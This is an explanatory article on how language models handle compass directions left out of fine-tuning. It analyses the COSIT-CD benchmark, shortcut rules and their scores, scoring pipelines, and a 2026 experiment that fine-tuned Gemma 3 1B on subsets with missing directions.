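# How language models generalise to spatial directions absent from their training data

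## What does it mean for a direction to be absent from training?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Its behaviour depends on the text its developers trained it on. To find out how far that behaviour extends beyond the text, researchers can leave something out of the training data on purpose and then test the model on it. Spatial directions (north, south-west, left, above) are a common subject for such tests because robots and navigation software need them, there are only a handful, and anyone can work out the right answers exactly.

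Suppose a researcher has a few thousand compass questions. In a typical one, a person walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model must name the direction of the lake, which is west. The researcher deletes every question with "north-east" in its text or answer and trains the model further on the rest. The researcher then tests the model on a question in which a person walks south-east along the north-east shore, so the right answer is south-west. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test. The meaning of a right or wrong answer depends on what else the model has learned from and exactly what the researcher removed.

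### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough text, the model has learned grammar, facts and much about how people use a word like "north". The small model in the compass study, Gemma 3 1B, has about one billion weights. Google DeepMind pretrained it on two trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), using a variant called distillation, in which the small model learns to match the probabilities of a larger one. They then trained it further to follow instructions.

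Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specific dataset. It makes the same kind of adjustment to the same weights as pretraining, and Andreakis and colleagues let it change all of them. It differs mainly in scale. Their full set of compass questions has 5,760 short items, while pretraining used two trillion tokens. Fine-tuning therefore builds on what the model learned in pretraining. It can teach the model what sort of answer a compass question requires without teaching it what "north" means.

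Test items are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, as when a researcher shuffles the questions, trains on four fifths and tests on the rest. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers and described such random splits as the usual practice for decades. They also collected cases of models that scored very well on these splits using simple heuristics that failed on other data. This is especially likely with compass questions, because a test question from a random split often differs from a training question only in a verb or a pronoun. Out-of-distribution items differ from the training data in a known way, and withholding a direction from training is one way to create them.

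### Directions as vectors

With east on the horizontal axis and north on the vertical axis, each of the eight compass directions is an arrow of length one. In the numbers below, 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded to two decimal places.

| Direction | Unit vector (east, north) | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| north | (0, 1) | south |
| east | (1, 0) | west |
| south | (0, −1) | north |
| west | (−1, 0) | east |
| north-east | (0.71, 0.71) | south-west |
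| south-east | (0.71, −0.71) | north-west |
| south-west | (−0.71, −0.71) | north-east |
| north-west | (−0.71, 0.71) | south-east |

Each of the four intercardinal directions is the sum of two cardinal ones, scaled to length one. North plus east is (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1), and dividing by √2 gives (0.71, 0.71), which is north-east. Changing the sign of both coordinates gives the opposite direction, so the opposite of north-east is (−0.71, −0.71), which is south-west.

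In the lake question, someone on the north-east shore is north-east of the water, so the lake lies along the negative of that vector, to the south-west. On the north-east shore of an island, the sea lies outward, so the sign stays positive and the answer is north-east. The heading, or direction of travel, does not affect either answer, but it must be at right angles to the direction that names the shore.

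In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) chose spatial problems for a large reasoning test because a program can generate them with answers that are correct by construction. They confirmed the answers with a separate logic solver. Spatial mistakes are also easy to interpret. An answer 180 degrees off suggests a lost minus sign, and one 90 degrees off suggests that the model confused the heading with the side. With eight possible answers, random guessing scores 12.5%.

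Some tests rely on an implicit convention to calculate the answer. In *DecompSR*, objects sit on a grid, and the answer is "right" only if the two objects are in the same row. An object three squares to the right and one up therefore counts as upper-right, although it would fall in the east sector of a compass divided into eight equal sectors.

### Four kinds of absence

The sixteen simplest shore questions cover eight shores, once for a lake and once for an island. A researcher can remove north-east from them in more than one way.

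A held-out word is a direction that appears in neither the questions nor the answers of the fine-tuning data. Holding out north-east means removing both questions about a north-east shore, the question about the south-west shore of a lake, because its answer is north-east, and any question with a traveller heading north-east. The model could then be tested on a question about the north-east shore of a lake.

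A held-out answer is a direction that appears in the fine-tuning questions but is never the correct answer there. If north-east is held out, a question about the north-east shore of a lake can stay, since its answer is south-west. Questions about the south-west shore of a lake and the north-east shore of an island both have north-east as their answer, so the researcher removes them from the fine-tuning data and uses them as the test.

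A held-out combination is a pair of parts that each occur in training but never together. Here the researcher removes only the north-east shore of an island. The training data still includes north-east shores of lakes, the seven other shores of islands, and "north-east" as the right answer for the south-west shore of a lake. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) built a grid-world version by keeping targets to the south-west out of training.

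Sometimes the training data includes every direction but lacks long chains of relations. If the church is east of the school and the mill is north of the church, the mill is north-east of the school. That inference takes two hops, where a hop is one stated relation in the chain. A researcher can train a model on chains of one and two hops and test it on chains of five. McPheat and colleagues test chains of up to 100 hops.

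The labels depend partly on what counts as a part. "North-east" is a single entry in the table above, but its spelling contains "north" and "east", and the software that splits text into tokens may separate them. If these count as parts, a held-out "north-east" is a new combination of two familiar ones. If "north" and "north-west" were also withheld, "north-east" would no longer combine two familiar parts, which is a more severe kind of absence even though few words are missing.

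### Systematicity, and why some absences are harder

The thinking behind these tests goes back at least to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand one sentence can also understand related ones. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary", for example, also understands "Mary saw John". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates the argument: a system that stores the first thought as a relation with separate terms can also form the second by swapping those terms. A neural network might instead store each sentence as an unanalysed whole, in which case handling one would not guarantee that it could handle the other.

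Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. One would expect this behaviour of a systematic mind, but it does not establish systematicity. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) emphasises that Fodor and Pylyshyn meant a property of mental representations. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a language with four sentences. A list of all four would produce perfect behaviour without explaining why the list is complete. Eight directions are also few enough to list. A memorised table of opposites gives the same answers as negating a direction's vector, and researchers can only hope to tell the two apart by leaving a row of the table out of training.

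Whether leaving it out makes a reasonable test depends on what remains. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, set out the standard conditions. They write a task with K parts as

f(c₁, …, c_K) = g(φ₁(c₁), …, φ_K(c_K)).

Each part c has its own rule φ, and g combines the rules' outputs. In the shore questions, φ₁ converts "north-east shore" into (0.71, 0.71), φ₂ converts "lake" into −1 and "island" into +1, and g multiplies the two outputs. The training data must contain every value of every part at least once, and the test data contain combinations that the training data lack.

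A held-out combination meets this requirement, because the other fifteen questions are enough to determine both factors. A held-out answer also meets it, because both shores, the lake and the island all still occur in the questions. However, "north-east" is then never the correct answer in training, so each step of fine-tuning lowers its probability while raising that of the correct answer. The model could therefore learn the sign rule and also learn never to answer "north-east".

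A held-out word fails the requirement because nothing in the fine-tuning data gives φ₁ a value for "north-east". The model has to get that value from pretraining or work it out from the spelling, and then connect it to a rule it learned from other words. This should be harder than handling a held-out answer, and Andreakis and colleagues measured much lower accuracy when they withheld direction words than when they withheld one answer.

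Long chains are hard for a different reason. The model has to apply a familiar step more times than it did in training, and errors accumulate. If it got each hop right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would complete ten hops without error about 60% of the time and fifty hops about 8% of the time. It may also have learned a procedure that works only for short chains, in which case accuracy falls sooner. More training data of the same sort may not help. Kim and Linzen found something similar in *COGS* (2020), a test in which models convert English sentences into logical formulas. Raising the number of training examples for each controlled word from one to 100 clearly improved accuracy when the test put that word in a new position, but not when the test used new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting.

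In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) attribute a gap of this kind to how well the training data support the intended rule. In the easy *COGS* task, the data strongly support the one generalisation the model needs. In the hard task, the data leave the target ambiguous or even contradict it. Holding out a direction can create the same ambiguity. A model could fit seven training directions equally well by memorising a row for each or by learning a general rule that uses a minus sign, and the rule is the obvious choice only to someone who already has the geometry in mind.

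### Absent from fine-tuning, present in pretraining

Besides the fine-tuning data, a model learns from its pretraining text. Two trillion tokens of text will certainly include "north-east", along with shores, islands and plain statements about opposite directions. For an ordinary direction word, "absent" therefore nearly always means absent from fine-tuning only. Xu and colleagues use the term "combination leakage" for the general problem that pretraining may already have included the combinations a test is supposed to introduce for the first time. Google DeepMind removes known evaluation sets from its pretraining data but acknowledges that some risk of contamination remains. Even a perfect filter of this kind would remove copies of test questions but not everyday uses of "north-east". Hupkes and colleagues accordingly classify tests by where the change in data occurs. The data in a compass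 test can differ sharply from the fine-tuning data but hardly at all from the pretraining data.

Exposure during pretraining affects test scores. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that the accuracy of pretrained models dropped drastically when words in a compositional test were replaced with words that had not occurred in pretraining, while models without pretraining did about as well as before. Some of the pretrained models' apparent skill at combining parts was probably familiarity with the words. Jabbar and colleagues, however, argue that pretraining can resolve an ambiguity in the training data without defeating the purpose of the test. That seems right if the test is meant to show whether a model can use what it already knows, but much less so if it is meant to show what the model can derive from a limited set of examples.

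Researchers have three ways around the problem. The easiest is to accept the pretrained model and control only the fine-tuning split, as in the compass study. This narrows the question to whether a rule learned from some directions during fine-tuning transfers to a direction that appeared only in pretraining. Failures are quite informative because the model had seen the word in pretraining and still did not connect it to the task, but successes are harder to attribute to the fine-tuning data.

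Experimenters who train a network from scratch can be sure that a direction was absent, because the network sees only their dataset. Ruis and colleagues did this with more than 300,000 demonstrations in their grid world, so any direction they left out was completely absent from training. However, their network also never saw the ordinary English from which a pretrained model might learn that south-west lies between south and west, so its failures do not apply directly to the models people use.

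The remaining option is to invent words. McPheat and colleagues replace the direction words with random nonsense and introduce the replacements through examples in the prompt, so the model learns them in context, without any change to its weights. Pretraining is very unlikely to have used such a word as a direction. However, the word may break into odd tokens, so a wrong answer could come from trouble with the word rather than the geometry. The direction itself is also still familiar, because a model that maps the nonsense word onto "left" has only learned another name for it.

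## How is a compass test built, and what do its scores reveal?

Andreakis and colleagues took their compass questions from a benchmark that Cohn and Blackwell (2024) introduced in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*. Its 5,760 questions are now called COSIT-CD, after the conference on spatial information theory where the paper appeared. Cohn and Blackwell also wrote 100 easier questions, such as which way someone is facing if they are watching the sunset. All eight models they tested got more than 80% of the easier questions right, but none reached 60% on COSIT-CD.

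### The six templates

A program generates the questions from six sentence templates:

| Template | Example situation | What the model must locate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | walking south along the east shore of a lake | the lake | west |
| T2 | the same, then turning round to go back | the lake | west |
| T3 | walking south along the east side of a park | the bandstand at the park's centre | west |
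| T4 | walking east along the south side of an east–west road | the road | north |
| T5 | walking south along the east shore of an island | the sea | east |
| T6 | the same, then turning round to go back | the sea | east |

The program varies the verb (ten options, from "walking" to "unicycling"), the person form (I, we, you, he, she or they) and the heading, which can be any of the eight directions. Each heading allows only two sides, the ones at right angles to it. The total is therefore

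6 templates × 10 verbs × 6 person forms × 8 headings × 2 sides = 5,760,

or 960 questions per template. Each direction is the right answer 720 times.

The verb and the person form don't change the correct answer, so the benchmark contains only 96 different spatial problems, each in 60 wordings. The wordings show whether a model's accuracy depends on irrelevant details. In 2024 the verb made little difference, but models did best when the question addressed "you".

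### One step from question to answer

As in the earlier shore questions, a lake is in the opposite direction from the side named in the question, and the sea is in the same direction. Someone walking on a lake's east shore has the lake to the west and land to the east, while someone on an island's east shore has the island to the west and the sea to the east. The park and road questions work like the lake ones, because the bandstand and the road both lie inward from the edge where the person is walking. If the vector s stands for the side, the answer is −s in T1 to T4 and s in T5 and T6.

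This rule doesn't use the walker's heading. Turning round swaps the walker's left and right, but the water stays in the same compass direction because the walker hasn't moved. The road's axis in T4 only repeats information the heading already gives. The heading does matter in other tests. One task in *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) gives a path in compass directions and asks for that path as left, right, forward and backward moves, so the answer for each step depends on the direction of the one before.

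COSIT-CD therefore never requires two spatial operations in a row, even for intercardinal directions. Cohn and Blackwell (2026), in *QSTRBench*, a more formal test of spatial and temporal reasoning, suggest that problems with intercardinals are two-hop problems because north-east is made up of north and east. Reversing north-east does change two signs instead of one, but neither change depends on the other, and a model that has learned that south-west is the opposite of north-east needs only one look-up.

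### What simple wrong rules score

The questions are so regular that one can calculate what a wrong rule would score without running a model. The table gives the percentage of right answers for several such rules.

| Rule | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the heading, or reverse it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
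| Repeat the side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Turn the heading a quarter turn clockwise | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reverse the side | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Answer correctly, but reverse the answer if the walker turns round | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Answer correctly, but give the road's own direction in T4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |

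The quarter-turn rule scores 50% because each heading appears equally often with each of its two possible sides. A clockwise quarter turn from south gives west, which is right on the east shore of a lake and wrong on the west shore. A counterclockwise rule would get the other half right.

Different rules can therefore earn the same total score. One rule that scores 66.7% ignores the difference between a lake and an island, while another with the same score handles that difference perfectly but wrongly treats turning round as relevant. A rise from 33.3% to 66.7% isn't necessarily progress, because a model could achieve it by switching from always repeating the side to always reversing it.

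The size of the errors helps only a little in telling the rules apart. Repeating the heading always gives an answer 90 degrees off, while every mistake from the side rules or the quarter-turn rule is 180 degrees off. The breakdown by template separates all the rules in the table except repeating the heading and reversing it, which one can distinguish by reading the answers.

### Scores without fine-tuning

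Cohn and Blackwell tested eight models in 2024. They followed up with 28, including the earlier eight, in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (2025). Andreakis and colleagues added four small models in November 2026. These are some of the results, all without fine-tuning on compass questions:

| Published | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
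| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Pro (lowest of eight) | 0.25 |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (highest of eight) | 0.595 |
| 2025 | OLMo 2 (lowest of 28) | 0.16 |
| 2025 | Mistral Small 24B (best model run on a laptop) | 0.41 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 preview | 0.83 |
| 2025 | o1 (highest of 28) | 0.92 |
| 2026 | Gemma 3 1B | 0.04 |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.13 |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.18 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.22 |

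In 2024 all eight models answered 294 of the questions correctly, and none answered another 628 correctly. More than half of these 628 were T4 questions. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the answer was west, but never "west" when it was east. Every rule in the table of wrong rules treats east and west alike, so none of them can explain this asymmetry.

By 2025 the best score had risen to 0.92, achieved by o1, an OpenAI model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. However, o1 scored only 0.55 on T4, the template about roads. Since all templates have the same number of questions, it must have averaged about 0.99 on the other five, so nearly all its errors were on T4.

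Intercardinal directions were usually harder than cardinal ones. Cohn and Blackwell reported in 2025 that every model except GPT-4.5 had higher overall accuracy on the cardinals, and that o1 used more reasoning tokens on the intercardinals. Some individual directions were exceptions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 0.83 on south-east but only 0.61 on north. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that two-part names such as "north-east" confuse language models, and they propose repeating the test in Finnish, Estonian or Breton, whose intercardinal names are not built from the cardinal ones.

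#### Was GPT-4.5 trained on the benchmark?

GPT-4.5 answered every question in five of the templates correctly and every T4 question incorrectly. Cohn and Blackwell found this suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on their benchmark. This was possible because they had archived the questions and answers online in 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. One of them had also used T1 to T3 as examples in talks.

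The T4 errors suggest a more ordinary explanation, that GPT-4.5 took "In which direction is the road?" to mean "Which way does the road run?" In 91% of the errors, it gave a direction along the road, 90 degrees from the right answer. In the rest, it gave the road's axis, such as "north-south". Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge that the wording is ambiguous and that adding "from you" might have made it clearer, but they doubt that wording alone explains why T4 was so hard for models in general.

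Memorisation does not easily explain the failures, because the archive includes the T4 answers and a model that had memorised it should have got those right too. The scores do not rule out that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on some of the questions or similar ones. But GPT-4.5's score of 83.3% is what a model would get if it could apply the rule but misread one template.

#### Models of 2026

Gemma 3 1B scored 4.38%, well below the chance rate. Andreakis and colleagues found that 71.62% of its wrong answers repeated a direction from the question, usually the first one. In COSIT-CD the first direction is the heading, which is never the right answer. If Gemma had repeated the second direction instead, it would have scored 33.3% with no better grasp of geometry. The model reached 100% after suitable fine-tuning, so it is not too small for the task.

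Andreakis and colleagues compared their results with scores from 2024 and 2025 and did not run newer frontier models. Related tests suggest that those scores are out of date. *QSTRBench*, published by Cohn and Blackwell in May 2026, includes 99 questions about a formal system of compass relations. Some require the model to reverse a relation, and others require it to combine two. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 99 correctly. Thirty of the 33 model configurations got every reversal right, and Cohn and Blackwell suggest this is probably because opposite directions occur often in training data. COSIT-CD requires no operation except reversal, so a current frontier model would probably do very well on it, at least outside T4.

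Inferring one test score from another is still risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 99 compass questions correctly but scores 15.15% on *snorkel spatial*, a text-based grid-world test from the data company Snorkel AI. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, leads that test with 99%.

### From an answer to a score

Cohn and Blackwell instruct the models to reply with only one of the eight directions, and the instruction ends with "No yapping." A program then compares the reply with the right answer. In the strictest comparison, exact match, the two must be identical. Cohn and Blackwell use a slightly looser version that ignores capitalisation, stray punctuation and spaces, and accepts a sentence such as "The lake is to the west".

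The scoring rule can change a result greatly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a model that scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% when the right answer only had to come at the start of the reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of answers to mathematics problems with three programs for finding the final answer, and the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A rule can also be too loose. A program that only checked whether "west" appeared in a reply would also accept "south-west".

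An answer is invalid if the program cannot read it as one of the eight directions. In 2024, 1,762 of the 46,080 replies broke the required format, and about 90% of those were replies to T4, typically "north-south" or "east to west". GPT-4 Turbo broke the format on 618 questions, and none of those replies was correct. Leaving invalid answers out of the total raises a model's score. For a model with 618 invalid answers and an accuracy of 50%, the score would rise to 56%.

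Gemma 3 1B probably also lost some points for not answering in the required one-word format. Andreakis and colleagues noticed that it kept to this format better when the prompt included examples.

Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before answering. GPT-5.1 scored 0.22 on all of *QSTRBench*, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 scored about 0.9. GPT-5.1 used an average of 24 tokens per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5 and 1,845 for GPT-5.2. Cohn and Blackwell now advise against telling models "No yapping", because it may stop those without built-in reasoning from working through the problem.

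#### Why run the same test more than once?

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. Even then, cloud services can give different answers to the same question. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, attribute this to parallel processing, where the order of calculations can vary, and to small differences in arithmetic between machines. They ran COSIT-CD up to 30 times per model. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 0.55 to 0.59.

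To express the remaining uncertainty, they use a prediction interval, the range in which the average of another n runs should fall 95% of the time:

x̄ ± t · s · √(2/n).

Here x̄ is the average score over n runs, s is the standard deviation, and t is a factor from Student's t-distribution that is larger when there are fewer runs. With three runs, t is about 4.3, so a standard deviation of 0.001 would give an interval of the average plus or minus 0.0035. Blackwell and colleagues found that three runs were nearly always enough to make the interval no more than 0.01 wide when the temperature was zero and the seed was fixed.

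Many of the published scores come from a single run. Cohn and Blackwell ran every model once in 2024, and they ran o1 only once in 2025 because each run cost about $458. A one-point difference between two single-run scores means little, but the nine-point difference between GPT-4.5 and o1 is probably real. Extra runs reduce only random error, so they would not help with a model that consistently misreads the road question.

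## What happens when fine-tuning leaves out some directions?

Andreakis and colleagues asked whether a model small enough to run on a robot could learn to answer compass questions reliably. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on eleven selections from COSIT-CD and tested each model on other questions. Two selections (Experiments 1 and 8) left out no template or direction and serve as controls. After the researchers removed all questions with one particular answer from the training data, the model still got 93.89% of those questions right, but a model trained without the words "north-east" and "south-west" scored 33.33%. They conclude that a small model cannot work out a direction missing from its training data. However, the two experiments probably differ in more ways than they intended.

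### Training and controls

They trained the instruction-following version of the model, gemma-3-1b-it, on a single consumer graphics card. Training ran for five epochs, or passes through the training questions, and adjusted all the weights after every eight questions. They had first tried several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, along with different batch sizes and numbers of epochs. They used a combination that reached 100% accuracy for every later run. This makes the runs comparable, but the best settings for familiar directions may not be the best for missing ones. Each run used a single random seed, which determines things like the order of the training questions.

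Before fine-tuning, the model scored 4.38%, which is below chance because it so often repeated a direction from the question. This repetition accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. About 1,563 of the model's 5,508 wrong answers were not repetitions. Counting all 252 correct answers as non-repeating too, at most about 14% of the non-repeating answers were correct, which is close to the chance rate.

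The effect was strongest in T4. A typical T4 question has someone walking east along the south side of a road that runs east to west, so it names three directions, none of which is the correct answer. The untrained model scored 1.98% on T4, and 97.87% of its wrong answers repeated one of those directions.

In Experiment 1, Andreakis and colleagues trained the model on a random selection of about 78% of the benchmark, and it scored 100%. They label the test set "Entire Benchmark", but the model was probably trained on 4,500 questions and tested on the other 1,260. One of the untrained model's reported scores on the same test is 11.43%, which matches 144 right answers out of 1,260 but no whole number out of the full 5,760. In Experiment 8, the model was trained on 80% of the questions for each direction and again scored 100%.

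The controls show that a model of this size can do the task and that the training method works, but they are weak evidence that the model learned any geometry. A random selection of 4,500 questions includes about 47 of the 60 wordings of each spatial problem, so a model could also score 100% by memorising the 96 answers and ignoring the verb and the pronoun.

### One missing answer

In Experiment 5, Andreakis and colleagues held out all 720 questions whose answer was one particular direction, trained the model on the other 5,040, and tested it on the 720. They give north as an example, and the structure is the same for any of the eight directions.

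The model got 676 of the 720 right. All 44 errors were in T3, the template about a bandstand at the centre of a park. Each template has 960 questions spread evenly over eight answers, so each contributes 960 / 8 = 120 questions to the test. Accuracy on T3 was therefore

(120 − 44) / 120 = 63.3%,

while accuracy on the other five templates was 100%.

This is a good result, given that "north" was never a correct answer in training. The model went through 3,150 weight updates (5,040 questions, five epochs, batches of eight) without learning to avoid the word. One possible reason is that "north" still occurred in the questions. In later experiments, Andreakis and colleagues compare training the model to predict the whole text with training it to predict only the answer. If Experiment 5 used the first method, the model was still trained to produce "north" in the questions.

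Andreakis and colleagues think the model had trouble only with T3 because "side" always calls for the opposite direction there, so the model could rely on a shallow shortcut. They say "shore" forced it to learn something deeper, because the word calls for the opposite direction at a lake and the same direction on an island. However, T4 also uses "side", always with the same rule as T3, and the model made no errors on T4.

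It helps to look at which phrases remained in the training data. The table assumes that north is the missing answer.

| Template | Phrase in the test | Closest phrases left in training |
|---|---|---|
| T1, T2 | south shore of a lake | south shore of an island; north shore of a lake |
| T3 | south side of a park | north side of a park; no "south side" anywhere |
| T4 | south side of a road | north side of a road; no "south side" anywhere |
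| T5, T6 | north shore of an island | north shore of a lake; south shore of an island |

In the shore questions, the model had seen the phrase "south shore" or "north shore" before, and only the combination with a lake or an island was new. It had never seen "south side", because both templates that use "side" have north as the answer whenever the side is south. It had seen "south" only as a heading, as an answer, before "shore", and in descriptions of which way a road runs. This made T3 and T4 harder than the rest.

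T4 may be the exception because its questions can be answered by elimination. The road question above names east, south and west, and the answer is north, the remaining cardinal direction. Every T4 question names three of the four cardinal directions, or three of the four intercardinals, and the answer is the fourth. A model that learned to answer T4 by elimination would choose north even if north had never been a correct answer before. In T3, elimination leaves two candidates. This is only a conjecture, but deleting the clause about which way the road runs could test it.

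The 44 errors also show that the model was somewhat sensitive to wording. The T3 part of the test contains two spatial problems, a person heading east and a person heading west along the south side of the park, each in 60 wordings. If the model had treated all wordings alike, it would have made 0, 60 or 120 errors. It must therefore have answered at least one problem correctly for some verbs or pronouns and incorrectly for others. In Experiments 1 and 8, changes in wording caused no errors.

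### Two missing words

In Experiment 11, Andreakis and colleagues excluded "north-east" and "south-west" from the training prompts. The model scored 33.33% on the held-out questions, with exactly 50% on each of templates T1 to T4 and 0% on T5 and T6.

They attribute both failures to the model using the heading instead of the side. They report that it repeated the heading in T5 and T6, and they think it applied the right operation to the heading in T1 to T4.

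The explanation works for T5 and T6 but not for T1 to T4. There the right operation is reversal, and a reversed heading is always 90 degrees from the correct answer, so a model that reversed the heading would score 0%. The table compares the observed pattern with several rules.

| Rule | T1 to T4 | T5 and T6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Observed in Experiment 11* | *50* | *0* | *33.3* |
| Reverse the heading in T1 to T4, repeat it in T5 and T6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
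| Turn the heading a quarter turn in every template | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Turn the heading a quarter turn in T1 to T4, repeat it in T5 and T6 | 50 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Always choose the same one of two opposite directions in T1 to T4, repeat the heading in T5 and T6 | 50 | 0 | 33.3 |

Two of these rules reproduce the scores. A quarter turn would be an odd rule for the model to learn, because half the training questions contradict it. A fixed choice between two opposite directions seems more plausible. Suppose the person is heading north-west along the shore of a lake, so the lake must be to the north-east or south-west. A model that always answers "south-west" will be right on the north-east shore and wrong on the south-west shore.

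GPT-4 Turbo's preference for "east" over "west" was a bias of this kind. Cohn and Blackwell found another in one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered "north" 138 times when the correct answer was south, but "south" ten times when the correct answer was north.

The size of the errors in T1 to T4 would help identify their cause. Under either rule that fits, every wrong answer is 180 degrees off. Errors of 90 degrees would instead suggest that the model handled half of the sides correctly and fell back on the heading for the others. Neither size would be surprising, because among the models that Cohn and Blackwell tested in 2025, the most common error was 90 degrees for eleven and 180 degrees for five.

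The 0% score on T5 and T6 is the more revealing failure. The sea lies in the same direction as the shore, so a model can answer an island question by copying the shore word, without knowing what "north-east" means or what its opposite is. The model failed to choose the right word to copy, which is a different problem from failing to infer the meaning of a missing direction. Andreakis and colleagues nearly make this point when they write that the model lost "positional attention", but their broader conclusion is about inferring directions.

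### What else disappeared from training?

COSIT-CD makes it difficult to remove only two intercardinal words. The heading is always at right angles to the side. North-east and south-west lie on one diagonal, and north-west and south-east lie on the other. If the heading is on one diagonal, the side must be on the other, which allows only these pairs:

| Heading | Possible sides |
|---|---|
| north-east or south-west | north-west or south-east |
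| north-west or south-east | north-east or south-west |

Every intercardinal question therefore contains either "north-east" or "south-west". Removing all prompts with either word removes all 2,880 intercardinal questions, including every occurrence of "north-west" and "south-east". The model would then train only on north, south, east and west, with no two-part direction names in the questions or answers.

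This follows from the benchmark's structure and the experiment's description, but Andreakis and colleagues may have done something else. Their percentages suggest how many questions the test had. On the Experiment 11 test set, the untrained model scored 3.82% without examples in the prompt, 0.21% with 16 examples and 3.47% with 400. These scores fit a test of 1,440 questions, with 55, 3 and 50 right answers, or one of 2,880 questions, with 110, 6 and 100. The smaller test is more likely, because with 2,880 questions all three counts would be even by chance only about one time in eight.

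A test of 1,440 questions could mean that Andreakis and colleagues removed all 2,880 intercardinal questions and tested the model on half of them. It could also mean that their filter checked only the heading or only the side. Exactly 1,440 questions have north-east or south-west as the side, and another 1,440 have one of them as the heading. Such a filter would have left both words in the training data in the other position, so the experiment would not have held out any words. Their published scripts should show which explanation is correct.

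A filter on one position would explain the strange behaviour in T5 and T6 well. Suppose the filter removed the questions with north-east or south-west as the side. In the remaining intercardinal questions, those two words are always headings, while north-west and south-east are always sides. The model could then find the side by looking for "north-west" or "south-east" anywhere in the sentence. For islands, copying that word always gives the right answer in training. In the test the two pairs of words swap roles, so a model using this shortcut would copy the heading and score 0%. Filtering on the heading would create the same problem with the pairs reversed.

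The shortcut does not explain the results on the other templates, T1 to T4, because the model would reverse the heading and again score 0%, not 50%. Random guessing also seems unlikely. In a test of 1,440 questions, T1 to T4 would account for 960, and a model choosing at random between two opposites would get exactly 480 of those right only about 2.6% of the time. An exact half suggests that the model's answers depended on the direction words and hardly at all on the verb or pronoun. If so, the test amounts to 24 spatial problems, of which the model solved eight, and the large number of questions makes the result look more precise than it is.

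### Can the model infer a direction it has not trained on?

Andreakis and colleagues conclude from Experiment 11 that a small language model "cannot organically deduce unobserved spatial operands", meaning directions absent from its training. Their first requirement for a good training dataset is that it include every direction. This is sensible as practical advice, because including all eight directions is easy and the controls trained on all eight reached 100%.

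It goes too far as a claim about what the model can infer. In Experiment 5, the model reliably produced an answer that had never been correct in training, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the model can only give answers it has practised. This result does not contradict Experiment 11, because a held-out answer still occurs in the questions, while a held-out word does not.

In Experiment 11, the model transferred some of what it had learned. Whether the filter removed all intercardinal questions or checked only one position, the correct answers in the test were directions that had never been correct answers in training. The model still got half of T1 to T4 right, four times the chance rate. Its score on the whole test rose from 3.82% before fine-tuning to 33.33% after. It may have transferred only the rule that the answer lies at right angles to the heading.

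The gap of about 60 points between the two experiments therefore has several possible causes. The table shows how much else may have changed.

| | Experiment 5 | Experiment 11, all prompts with either word removed | Experiment 11, only one position checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions removed | 720 | 2,880 | 1,440 |
| Questions left for training | 5,040 | 2,880 | 4,320 |
| Directions that are never the correct answer | 1 | 4 | 2 |
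| Directions missing from all training questions | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 93.89% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

If they used the full filter, the poor result may reflect the loss of a whole class of directions, and the model might do much better with only one word missing. If the filter checked one position, the result would indicate that the model associates a word with the role it had in training. That would support the view of Andreakis and colleagues that the model matches patterns, but not their claim about missing vocabulary, because the result does not involve unseen words.

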